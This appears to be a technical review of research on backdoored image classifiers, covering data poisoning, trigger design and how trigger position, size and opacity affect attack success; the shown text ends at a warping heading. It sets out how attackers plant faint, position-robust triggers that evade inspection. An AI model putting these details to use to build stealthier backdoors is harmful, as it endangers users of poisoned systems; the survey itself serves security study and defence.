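# How Backdoor Triggers in Image Classifiers Respond to Changes in Position, Size, Opacity and Blending

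## Backdoored image classifiers, their triggers and how success is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in such a network. The network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but outputs a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class, when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small square in a corner, a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses or a faint image laid over the whole picture.

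When a backdoored classifier is in use, the trigger may appear in a different position, at a different size or more faintly than in the training images. In early experiments, such changes often stopped the backdoor from working, and some defences rely on this. In later experiments, networks that a defender had treated to remove a backdoor sometimes still responded to an altered trigger. Comparing these results requires care because papers use the same word for different triggers and calculate attack success rates in different ways.

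### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

Attackers usually backdoor a classifier through data poisoning, which means adding altered images with false labels to the training set. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and added a trigger to the bottom right corner of each copy, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. They then gave every copy the attacker's chosen label, added the copies to the training set and trained a standard network on it. To fit the false labels, the network has to learn that the bright pixels override the digit. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

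Experiments with the single-pixel trigger covered all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The backdoored network failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped test images. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who checks only accuracy on clean images would not notice the attack.

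The same method worked on a detector of US road signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the detector labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it on a real stop sign had the same effect. In the digit experiment, the trigger sat in the same corner at the same size in every poisoned image, whereas Gu and colleagues scaled the sticker to each road sign, so the training images showed it in many places and at many sizes.

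Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few images. They attacked a face recognition system for 1,283 people, using a dataset of around 600,000 pictures. They used a blended trigger, which mixes a second picture, here a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, faintly into the whole photograph instead of stamping a patch on it. With the cartoon mixed in at 2% during training and at 20% in the test pictures, 115 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 83%.

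### One formula for patches and blends

Both kinds of trigger follow from one stamping formula:

poisoned image = (1 − α) · image + α · trigger

Here α is the opacity, from 0 (the trigger is absent) to 1 (it covers the picture completely). *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) gives every pixel its own α, so the formula describes patches as well as blends.

Photographs in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32×32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels in total. For a white 3×3 patch in the corner, α is 1 on the patch's nine pixels and 0 on the other 1,015, so the nine pixels turn white and the rest of the photograph stays the same. Lowering α to 0.2 on those nine pixels fades the patch. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a pixel of value 100 under the patch then becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. For a blended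 trigger, the trigger is a 32×32 picture and α is 0.2 everywhere, so all 1,024 pixels can change.

Summing α over the image gives 9 for the solid patch, 1.8 for the faded patch and about 205 for the blend. A blend that people hardly notice can therefore replace far more of the photograph than a solid white square does, and the same opacity of 0.2 replaces over 100 times as much in the blend as in the faded patch.

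The two papers below use "blended" for different triggers, so their results under that name are not results for the same attack. Li and colleagues use "Blended Attack" for the 3×3 patch faded to an opacity of 0.2. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "Blended" for a cartoon or noise picture laid over the whole image, as in Chen and colleagues' work.

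### What can change in a trigger

Li and colleagues describe a trigger by its location and appearance, both defined using the smallest box that contains every pixel with a non-zero α. The location is the position of the box's bottom right pixel. The appearance is the colours and arrangement of the trigger's pixels inside the box. Several kinds of change count as changes in appearance, and they can have different effects, so it helps to consider them separately.

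| Change | What it alters in the formula | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Position | which pixels have a non-zero α | the patch's shape, colours and opacity |
| Size | how many pixels have a non-zero α | the opacity and the general design |
| Opacity | the value of α on the trigger's pixels | the place, the outline and the trigger's own colours |
| Pixel value | the colours of the trigger itself | the place, the outline and α |

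Lowering a trigger's opacity changes a photograph differently from lowering its pixel value, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a fully opaque grey trigger pixel of value 128 lies over a light pixel of value 200. Halving the trigger's opacity gives 164, the average of the two values. Halving its pixel value at full opacity gives 64, a dark spot. Over a black background, both changes give 64. Gu and colleagues chose the bottom right corner of the MNIST images because it is always dark, so fading and darkening a trigger there have the same effect.

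Resizing a trigger can also shift its location. A patch that grows from 3×3 to 5×5 out of the image's bottom right corner keeps its bottom right pixel in place, whereas growing a patch around its centre moves that pixel. The box of a whole-image blend is the entire image, so the trigger can't be moved around like a patch. Its opacity is the most natural property to vary.

Lin and colleagues use "intensity" to mean how much the trigger changes the image, which covers opacity, size and amplitude (the height of a wave-like signal added to the image). This report uses the term "trigger strength" instead. A trigger variant is any version of a trigger that differs from the one used in training. Plain variants come from a simple, stated change, such as moving or fading the trigger, while optimised variants come from a search for a change that makes a particular model output the target class.

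### Matched and mismatched triggers

"Does the position of the trigger matter?" can mean two things. The first is whether a backdoor is easier to plant with the trigger in some places than in others, when the attacker keeps the trigger in the same place at test time. The second is what happens when the attacker plants the backdoor with the trigger in one place and then moves the trigger at test time.

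Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) answer the first question in *SoK*, for which they trained 11,120 backdoored models. For the patch triggers, they varied the size, position and colour of the patch and the share of poisoned images. They started with networks already trained on other images and retrained only the later layers. They tested each model with the same trigger used to train it. Patch size affected the success rate more than the share of poisoned images did. With AlexNet on MNIST, for example, white patches with sides 4% or 6% as long as the image's had success rates of about 10%, while 8% patches reached up to 80%. No position was best in every case. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches smaller than 8% did worse in the middle of the image than in the corners. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, only the middle worked well. They suggest this may be because the subjects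 of its photographs are less often centred.

These results don't show how a model will respond to a variant of the trigger it was trained on. When a small patch in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image scores 10% in these experiments, training has failed to plant a backdoor for that position. A model with a working backdoor for a corner patch may or may not respond when the patch moves to the middle, and only a mismatched test, in which the trigger differs from the one used in training, can show which.

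Lin and colleagues' design shows how the two questions relate. They trained one model for each trigger strength and tested every model at every strength, which gives a grid of training strength against test strength. Abad and colleagues in effect ran only the matched tests, which lie on the diagonal. This report is about the cells off the diagonal, where the trigger's strength at test time differs from its strength in training.

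The trigger at test time can differ from the one in training by accident, since a camera photographs a sticker from varying distances and angles and software may shrink or compress the picture. An attacker can also make them differ on purpose. Chen and colleagues added glasses to faces at an opacity of 0.2 in the poisoned images, so that a person checking the data would overlook them, and tested with the glasses at full opacity. With 57 poisoned images, the success rate was above 90% for medium-sized purple sunglasses but only 7.25% for large black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the thin frames cover too little of the face for the network to learn the trigger easily.

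The model can also change between training and testing. In purification, a defender alters a trained model's weights to remove a backdoor while keeping the model's normal accuracy, for instance by deleting some neurons and then training the rest a little longer. Any link between trigger and target class that remains in the purified model is called a residual backdoor.

### The attack success rate and its floor

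The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Papers differ on which test images they count. Li and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, while the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defines the rate over all test images.

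The choice of definition hardly matters for an attack that works almost every time, but it matters a good deal when the trigger has no effect. If the target class is "frog", a model unaffected by the trigger still labels pictures of frogs correctly, and the survey's definition counts each of these as a success for the attacker.

Let q be the share of test images in the target class, h the share of those that the model classifies correctly, and e the share of all other images that it mistakes for the target class. If the trigger has no effect, the attack success rate is q·h + (1 − q)·e over all test images and e when target-class images are excluded. For ten equally large classes, with h at 95% and e at 0.5%, these rates are 9.95% and 0.5%.

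The published numbers fit this. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks that a defence had stopped had success rates mostly between 0% and 3%. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the lowest success rates are about 9.8% on MNIST and about 10% on CIFAR-10. These numbers suggest fairly strongly that Lin and colleagues count target-class images. Their MNIST success rate is still 9.8% at an opacity of 0, when the images contain no trigger. If that figure left out the target class, the model would be mistaking nearly a tenth of the other digits for it, and its accuracy on clean images could not exceed about 91%, but the accuracies they plot for MNIST are above 95%.

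The floor may follow the target class's share of the test images. Lin and colleagues describe a rate of about 10% as a random guess, but on CelebA, which they sorted into eight classes of faces, guessing would give 12.5% and the floor is 28% to 30%, which would fit a large target class. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, guessing would give 2.3% and the floor is often below 0.5%, which would fit a rare target class. Abad and colleagues, who compute the rate on a test set in which every image carries the trigger, likewise report rates of around 10% for failed attacks on ten-class data and around 0% on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet.

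A rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 can mean no response to the trigger in a paper that counts target-class images, and a weak response in one that excludes them. If the model still assigns every stamped target-class image to the target class, a rate R over all images corresponds to (R − q) / (1 − q) without them, where q is the target class's share of the images. With ten equal classes, 19% becomes 10% and 55% becomes 50%, while 100% stays at 100%. Chen and colleagues also require the network to give the target person a probability above 0.85 before they count a success, which makes their measure stricter than the others.

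Even the error rate e varies somewhat, because a trigger hides part of the picture and can confuse a model that has no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues showed road signs stamped with the yellow square to a clean model, one trained without poisoned images, its average accuracy fell from 90% to 82%. Some of the extra mistakes may land in the target class, and a larger or more opaque variant will probably cause more of them. The most reliable floor for a given variant is therefore the rate at which a clean model assigns the same stamped images to the target class.

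## Moving a patch trigger to another place in the image

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a trigger moves after training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with the BadNets method and trained two convolutional networks on it, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The trigger was a fully opaque 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner, and a quarter of the training images carried it. The researchers then stamped the same square at other positions on the test images and plotted the attack success rate at each position as a heatmap. The rate was 100% in the original corner but below 50% two or three pixels away, a shift of less than a tenth of the image's width.

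Such a move is large relative to the trigger, even though it is small relative to the image. A 3×3 square that shifts sideways by two pixels still covers three of its original nine pixels, and after a shift of three pixels it covers none. A success rate just under 50% is also a strong response, since the floor in these experiments is close to zero. The response can disappear over longer distances. Mirroring the test images as a defence, which put a similar square in the bottom left corner, reduced the success rate to about 1% on both networks.

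### Where the trigger sat during training

Training on CIFAR-10 commonly includes padding each photograph with four pixels on every side and cutting out a random 32×32 window, which shifts the photograph by up to four pixels in each direction. If an attacker stamps the trigger before this step, the trigger shifts too. Of the 81 possible windows, 25 would contain the whole trigger, either in its original corner or shifted up, left or both by up to four pixels, and 32 would contain none of it. Training would therefore include many of the moves that halved the success rate.

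Li and colleagues, by contrast, cropped the clean photographs before stamping the trigger, according to their appendix, so the trigger stayed in its corner while the photographs shifted behind it. They don't mention random flips there, but a flip before stamping would not have moved the trigger either. The heatmap therefore shows how networks respond after training with the trigger in exactly one place.

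A second mismatched test gave less regular results. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) studied a backdoored face recognition network with 2,622 classes, one per person. Its trigger was a square pattern that earlier researchers had computed from the network itself, blended in at an opacity of 0.7. The success rate was 89% with the square in its original position. Moving the square could reduce this rate considerably, but the rate peaked locally when the shift was a multiple of eight pixels, and it rose when the square moved towards the centre of the image.

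In a second network, which sorts faces by age, placing the trigger in the centre gave no such advantage. The success rate never fell below 40%, even when Pasquini and Böhme removed the trigger, because the network assigned most of the faces it misclassified to the target class anyway. A 40% success rate for a moved trigger would therefore not show that this network responded to it, although the same rate would show a clear response on Li and colleagues' networks.

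### Why a convolutional network can be sensitive to position

Li and colleagues' heatmap shows that backdoors in two standard convolutional networks are sensitive to the trigger's position. *TrojViT* (2022) argues that backdoors in convolutional networks are not sensitive to position, because these networks extract local information. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over the whole image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly each place matches its pattern. If the image shifts by one pixel, so does the map. A trigger would therefore work anywhere if the image were endless, the network never reduced its resolution and the final step ignored location, but real classifiers depart from each of these conditions.

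When a filter hangs over the edge of an image, the network usually fills the missing places with zeros, which is called padding. A 3×3 filter centred on the image's corner pixel covers four real pixels and five zeros. If the trigger is in that corner, these nine values are the same in every poisoned image. If the trigger moves two pixels inward from both edges, the filter centred on the trigger's own corner covers the same four trigger pixels, but the other five pixels come from the photograph and vary between images. The network can thus learn a pattern that combines the trigger and the border, and that pattern occurs nowhere else in the image.

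There is some evidence that a trigger's surroundings matter in this way. In *One Pixel is All I Need*, Deng and Zhou (2024) drew a border around a 4×4 square trigger, in either the same colour or the opposite one, and the success rate rose considerably. They concluded that the effective trigger includes neighbouring pixels as well as the square. They did not vary the padding, so the role of the image's edge is still an inference.

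Networks also halve the width and height of their maps, either by moving the filter in steps of two pixels (a stride of two) or by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. A trigger that moves by one pixel falls differently across these blocks, so the next layer receives a different pattern instead of a shifted copy of the old one. A two-pixel move becomes an exact one-pixel shift after the first halving, but the second halving then causes the same problem. After three halvings, the result is an exact shifted copy only if the trigger moved by a multiple of eight pixels. VGG-19 halves its maps five times, reducing a 32-pixel side to a single value.

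This arithmetic may explain the peaks at multiples of eight in the face recognition network, which belongs to the same VGG family. Pasquini and Böhme suggested a different cause, JPEG compression, which processes images in blocks of 8×8 pixels. But when they skipped the JPEG compression after stamping, the success rates for shifted triggers changed by less than two percentage points, so that step can explain only very small peaks. They didn't test whether the halvings cause the peaks.

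The final layers can also make position matter. Some networks give each position in the final feature map its own weights, so training may link a filter's response to the target class only when it occurs in the bottom right corner. This is unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' heatmap, because the usual versions of VGG-19 and ResNet-34 for 32×32 images either reduce the final map to a single position or average over all positions before classifying. Image borders and downsampling are more likely causes there.

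Li and colleagues did not test the three explanations by changing the padding, the halvings or the final layers and redrawing the heatmap, so all three are inferred from how the networks work. Abad and colleagues also relied on inference when they concluded that convolutional networks sometimes exploit a trigger's absolute location. In their matched tests, success varied with the trigger's position, but this doesn't identify which part of the network is responsible.

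Experiments have tested a different cause, the range of trigger positions in the training data. When Li and colleagues trained the same two architectures on randomly flipped and shrunk poisoned images, flipping the test images no longer reduced the success rate, which stayed at 100% for the solid patch. *Explainability Matters* (2021) reports a similar result for chest X-rays, with a success rate of at least 96.3% when the black trigger was at random places in the training images. Padding and halvings therefore allow a network to tie a trigger to one place but don't force it to.

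If the trigger is always the same pattern in the same corner, the network can fit the poisoned images equally well by learning to respond to the pattern only in that corner or anywhere in the image. The clean images may make it more likely to learn the narrower rule. Many photographs contain small dark or light squares by chance, and because these photographs are correctly labelled, the network learns not to treat such squares as the trigger. Deng and Zhou propose a similar mechanism, which they call backdoor suppression, to explain why some images keep their correct label even with the trigger in its original place.

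Li and colleagues also examined what happens inside a network when the backdoor fails. They shrank stamped images by four pixels and randomly padded them back to full size, which moved the trigger and made it slightly smaller. The pixels that most influenced the output lay on the trigger before this change and mainly on the photographed object afterward. They also traced which channels contributed most to the output, layer by layer, for 100 images. For the altered images, these channels closely resembled those for clean images. The altered trigger therefore seems to have had little effect at any stage, rather than an early effect that was later outweighed. Because the trigger also changed size, its new position may not be the only cause.

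### Triggers photographed by a camera

A camera rarely records a trigger exactly where the attacker planned. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary backdoored network output the target class for none of the photographs shown, while the network trained on flipped and shrunken poisoned images output it for all of them. The test is mainly illustrative, because it covers only a few photographs, gives no success rates, and changes the trigger's size along with its position.

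Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested physical triggers on a larger scale in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* and found that they worked well. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without one of seven everyday objects, and trained face recognition networks with a quarter of the training data poisoned. Six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and coloured stickers, had success rates of 98% to 100% on VGG16, 95% to 100% on ResNet50 and 81% to 98% on DenseNet. Clip-on earrings did worse, at 69%, 58% and 85%. Clean models assigned about 10% of pictures to the target person, as expected with ten people.

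The training data can explain much of the difference between the two papers. Wenger and colleagues flipped their training pictures, rotated them by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 10% of their width and height, which is up to 22 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide. Because the triggers were objects that people wore in the photographs, they moved with the pictures. The volunteers also posed in many different settings, which must have added variation. The networks had therefore already been trained on sunglasses a few pixels from their usual place before they were tested.

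Wenger and colleagues also tested the network with the bandana backdoor on faces from phone videos, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Software had first detected and cropped each face, which would have returned the bandana to roughly its usual position in the image.

Wenger and colleagues' best-known finding about location comes from triggers that were in the same place in training and testing. They digitally moved objects on or off the face and trained new networks for each placement. On VGG16, moving the object off the face reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 69% for earrings, from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for sunglasses. On DenseNet, however, the bandana fell only from 98% to 95%, and sunglasses rose from 95% to 100%. These two off-face DenseNet models classified only 64% and 82% of clean faces correctly. Wenger and colleagues found that off-face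 backdoors made models more likely to classify clean faces as the target person, so the trigger probably doesn't account for all of the high success rate. These tests also don't show what happens if sunglasses slide from the eyes to the neck after training.

Pasquini and Böhme moved a physical trigger after training. Eight volunteers held a printed copy of the square in front of a webcam and lined it up with a frame on the screen. The frame marked the original position and various shifted, rotated and resized versions. For comparison, Pasquini and Böhme digitally stamped the same versions onto a clean picture of each volunteer. The trigger's position in the picture had a larger effect than printing and photographing it. Success rates were similar for printed and digital triggers, though the network's confidence was generally lower with the printed ones.

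### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square tiles, uses the same weights to convert each tile into a list of numbers, and lets every tile influence every other through self-attention. (The literature calls the tiles "patches", but this report uses "tiles" to avoid confusion with patch triggers.) Moving a trigger by exactly one tile does not change its position within the tile, so the first step of the network converts it in the same way as before.

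Deng and Zhou repeated Li and colleagues' position test on transformers and convolutional networks. They trained with a 4×4 white square in the bottom right corner and tested it at every possible position. On transformers, success rates were higher than on the convolutional networks and repeated in a regular pattern from tile to tile, so the trigger still worked well at the same spot in other tiles. With tiles 16 pixels wide, moving the trigger 16 pixels can therefore weaken the attack less than moving it two.

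Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, also report that position matters in a convolutional network, whereas a transformer still responds when the trigger moves to neighbouring tiles. Triggers that changed the pixels more strongly worked over a wider area than faint ones. However, their tests of the two networks differed in more than the type of network. The convolutional network was small, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 trigger. The transformer was pretrained on other images, classified 224×224 ImageNet photographs and had a trigger that filled one 16×16 tile. They also moved the transformer's trigger from tile to tile, which is the easiest kind of move for it. Deng and Zhou used the same trigger for both types of network, so their experiment is better evidence that the type of network makes a difference.

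The attack that Liu and colleagues later built succeeds 99.13% of the time on average, whichever tile contains the trigger. They trained that model with the trigger in several places and adjusted the trigger and the model to each other, so the result is little evidence of how well an ordinary backdoor works in new positions.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and assigns a class to each box. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) attacked four traffic-sign detectors, using a small blue square on the sign as the trigger. One version of the attack makes the detector misclassify the sign, and the other makes it omit the sign from its output. The attacker controls the training process and adds a penalty whenever the detector confidently assigns a sign with the trigger to its true class.

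Dunnett and colleagues trained some models with the square at a fixed place on the sign and others with the square at random places. They tested each model with triggers placed the same way as in its training.

| Detector | False class, fixed place | False class, random place | Disappearance, fixed place | Disappearance, random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96.4% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 83.7% |
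| Faster R-CNN | 97.8% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| DINO | 95.7% | 90.4% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 92.0% | 87.0% | 93.0% | 87.1% |

Random placement lowered the attack's success rate by one to ten percentage points. A "fixed" trigger stays in the same place on its sign, but signs appear all over a street scene, so the square does too. The detectors were therefore trained on much more varied trigger positions than Li and colleagues' classifiers, whose trigger always covered the same nine pixels.

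Training with varied trigger positions is not always enough to make a trigger work anywhere in the image. The success rate of an older disappearance attack, which only alters the training data, fell from 61.9% with fixed triggers to 32.8% with randomly placed ones on FCOS, and from 65.3% to 22.6% on YOLOv5. Random placement gave the detectors a harder task, which they only partly learned. Dunnett and colleagues' theoretical analysis similarly finds that a trigger works at any position only if the detector processes a pattern in nearly the same way wherever it appears and the training images show the trigger at random positions.

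They also tested the models on photographs of real signs with the square near the top, near the bottom or in both places. In the false-class attack, models trained on random positions did nearly as well as models trained on the matching position, succeeding on 67% to 86% of these signs compared with 68% to 90%. None of these tests moved the trigger on a model trained with it in a single place on the sign, so the results do not directly contradict Li and colleagues' heatmap.

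In a separate experiment on two of the detectors, Dunnett and colleagues replaced the blue square with a green, red, yellow or multi-coloured one. Success rates were 93% to 99%, compared with 84% to 93% for blue. They trained new models for each colour and tested them with that same colour, so the results don't show whether a model trained on a blue square would respond to a red one.

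## Fading, strengthening and resizing a trigger

Fading, strengthening or resizing a trigger changes its pattern, whereas moving it does not. Triggers weaker than the one used in training often fail, while stronger ones usually work.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments that produced their position heatmap, Li and colleagues also varied the brightness of the trigger, a black-and-grey square whose grey pixels had a value of 128. They left the square in its corner and gave the grey pixels other values, from 0 to 255, in the test images. Lower values sharply reduced the attack success rate, whereas higher values left it unchanged. Lowering the value reduces the contrast between the grey and black pixels, until at 0 the trigger is a plain black square. Raising it to 255 doubles the contrast. Li and colleagues concluded that backdoors are sensitive to a trigger's appearance, but this test supports that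 only for changes that weaken the pattern.

### Faint triggers in training, strong triggers in testing

Attackers benefit from this difference because a faint trigger in the training data is hard for a person to notice. Chen and colleagues exploited the difference in face recognition experiments with blended random noise. With 115 poisoned images and a training opacity of 0.2, the attack success rate was 54% at a test opacity of 0.2, 97% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.1.

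Adding more poisoned images helped but did not remove the weakness to fading. With 1,154 poisoned images, the success rates were 14% at a test opacity of 0.1, 93% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.5. Training at an opacity of 0.1 instead of 0.2 raised the rate for the faintest test trigger from 14% to 45%. Chen and colleagues used a stricter measure of success, so some of the low rates may not reflect weaker responses to the trigger.

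In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) combined a faint trigger with poisoned images that keep their correct labels. A network can normally learn to classify such images from their content and ignore the trigger, so the researchers first altered the photographs slightly to make them harder to classify. Their trigger was a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in each corner, which random flips and crops could not remove. They added 16 to the pixel values where the pattern is white and subtracted 16 where it is black, instead of replacing the pixels.

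Turner and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks for every target class with this faint trigger and tested them with both the faint trigger and the original, fully visible one. Whenever the faint trigger had a success rate above 20%, the visible one had a rate of essentially 100%. The success rate excludes images of the target class, so 20% already indicates a working backdoor. The result does not extend to networks in which training failed to plant a backdoor.

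### The strength grid for a square patch

Lin and colleagues produced their grids of training strength against test strength for seven attacks and four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA). The attacks included patches, blended pictures, wave-like stripes, JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, photo filters and slight warping. In each grid, they changed only one property of the trigger. They poisoned 10% of the training images on CelebA and 5% on the other datasets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the rest.

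The table below shows part of their grid for a square patch on CIFAR-10. Each row is one model, and a rate of about 10% means the model does not respond to the trigger.

| Training opacity | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 | Test 0.4 | Test 0.5 | Test 0.7 | Test 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
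| 0.5 | 42.7% | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.7 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 82.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 10.3% | 15.7% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

A model trained with a patch at 0.3 opacity assigns every image with a fully opaque patch to the target class. A model trained with the opaque patch does not respond at all to a patch at 0.3 opacity, although the gap between training and test opacity is the same.

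Modest fading barely weakens the attack. The model trained with a fully opaque trigger still has a 97% success rate when the trigger's opacity is reduced to 0.7, but the rate falls to 46% at 0.5 and 16% at 0.4. Excluding images already in the target class, the last two rates would be roughly 41% and 6%. For training opacities from 0.5 to 1.0, the success rate passes 50% at about half the training opacity. An attacker can therefore fade a trigger somewhat to evade a detector and keep most of its effect, as Lin and colleagues also showed.

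In the top row, training barely planted a backdoor, and even the opaque patch had a success rate of only 26%. The faintest usable training trigger depends on the number of poisoned images. When Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images instead of 5%, training with the trigger at 0.2 opacity gave a success rate of 71% when they tested at the same opacity and 97% at full opacity. Faint training triggers also lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points across the attacks they plotted.

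The other datasets show the same imbalance. Models trained at an opacity of 0.5 had success rates of 100% with the opaque patch on all four datasets. When models were trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.5, the rates were 22% on MNIST, 46% on CIFAR-10, 65% on GTSRB and 42% on CelebA. The GTSRB response is strong, but the CelebA response is weak because the rate there is about 30% even when the model doesn't respond to the trigger.

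Success rates in the steep part of the curve vary between models. Lin and colleagues report two more ResNet-18 models trained with the opaque patch, both with 10% of the images poisoned and apparently with the same settings. At a test opacity of 0.5, the attack succeeded 51% of the time on one model and 76% on the other. The imbalance is much larger than this variation, but one model's success rate in the steep part only roughly predicts how another model will respond.

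### Other networks

Lin and colleagues repeated the square-patch test on four other convolutional networks and three vision transformers. After training with an opaque patch, six of the seven networks did not respond at a test opacity of 0.2, with success rates of 10% to 11%. SimpleViT, a transformer, had a success rate of 70%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its much larger size, but they did not train smaller and larger versions to check. The transformer design alone can't be the reason, since the other two transformers did not respond.

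EfficientNet B0, a convolutional network, was an exception in the opposite direction. When Lin and colleagues trained and tested it at an opacity of 0.2, the success rate was 99%. The rate stayed above 99% up to a test opacity of 0.6, then fell to 62% at full opacity. The patch kept the same position and shape, so the drop came from its higher opacity alone. The same network trained at 0.3 had a rate of 100% at full opacity, which suggests that the drop occurs mainly when the training trigger is very faint.

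### Blended triggers

For the blended trigger in the CIFAR-10 results, Lin and colleagues laid a Hello Kitty picture over the whole image. The grid for this trigger has the same general pattern at much lower opacities.

| Training opacity | Test 0.05 | Test 0.1 | Test 0.15 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.2% | 11.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 37.9% |
| 0.05 | 46.1% | 82.2% | 91.8% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
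| 0.1 | 20.9% | 89.9% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 21.1% | 84.6% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 56.2% | 99.9% |

The cartoon tolerates less fading than the square patch, relative to its training opacity. For cartoons trained at opacities from 0.1 to 0.3, the success rate passes 50% at about 60% to 70% of the training opacity, compared with about half for the patch. Halving the opacity of a cartoon trained at 0.3 reduces the success rate to 14%, close to the floor.

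For the model trained at an opacity of 0.05, raising the test opacity from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the success rate from 46% to 94%. The rate falls to 88.5% at 0.3, so a stronger trigger is not always better here either.

Random noise was harder to learn than the cartoon on CIFAR-10. At a training and test opacity of 0.07, the success rate was 79% for the cartoon and 13% for the noise. When the model was trained with noise at an opacity of 0.01, raising the test opacity from 0.01 to 0.3 lowered the success rate from 11% to 5.4%. The heavier noise probably obscured photographs of the target class so much that the model no longer recognised many of them, which would push the rate below its usual minimum.

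Triggers that add a regular pattern of stripes gave similar results. A CIFAR-10 model trained with stripes of amplitude 10 had an attack success rate of 66% when the test stripes had the same amplitude and 96.5% when they had amplitude 20. A model trained at amplitude 20 also had a rate of 96.5% at test amplitude 20, but only 20% at test amplitude 10.

Lin and colleagues also tried blended triggers on YOLOv5, an object detector. The success rate was 92% when the cartoon's opacity was 0.1 in training and 0.3 in testing, but 24% when the opacities were reversed.

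### Larger and smaller patches

Shrinking a patch usually weakens the attack too. On CIFAR-10, an attack on a model trained with a flower patch 10 pixels wide succeeded 98% of the time at that width, 56% at 7 pixels and 17% at 5 pixels. When a model was trained with a 5-pixel flower, the attack succeeded 96% of the time with the flower enlarged to 10 pixels.

Shrinking and fading a trigger together can reduce its success rate more than either change alone. Lin and colleagues trained a model with a fully opaque patch 10 pixels wide, then varied the patch's opacity and width. Fading it to 0.7 opacity gave a success rate of 70%, shrinking it to 6 pixels gave 84%, and doing both gave 23%. A model may therefore respond to a trigger that is smaller or fainter but not to one that is both, as a sticker might be when seen from further away in poor light.

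Enlarging a patch is less reliable than making it more opaque. For a model trained on 128×128-pixel CelebA images with a flower patch 8 pixels wide, the trigger's success rate was almost 100% at widths of 8 and 10 pixels but fell to 37% at 12 pixels. At 24 pixels it was 29%, which means the model did not respond to the trigger.

Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between the larger patch and the smaller one. Making a patch more opaque changes the same pixels more strongly, whereas enlarging it moves its edges and details to new pixels. When a ring grows, for example, its line moves outwards, and the pixels it used to cover may end up in the empty centre or outside the ring. A filled shape can still cover many of its old pixels when it is enlarged.

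To check this, they compared a white ring with a fan-shaped flower on CelebA. When the model was trained with triggers 12 pixels wide and tested with triggers 24 pixels wide, the ring succeeded 35% of the time, close to the floor, and the flower 94%. This supports their explanation, but the two triggers also differed in colour and texture, so overlap may not be the only cause. A picture of a Pokémon worked at every width from 8 to 24 pixels on CelebA, even when the model was trained on it only at 8 pixels.

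The same Pokémon patch was less reliable on CIFAR-10. One model, trained with a patch 3 pixels wide and 5% of the training images poisoned, had a success rate of 48% when the patch was 10 pixels wide. Two others, both trained with 10% of the images poisoned and apparently with the same settings, had rates of 92% and 18%. The success rate of a much larger patch can therefore vary between training runs.

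### Warping and compression

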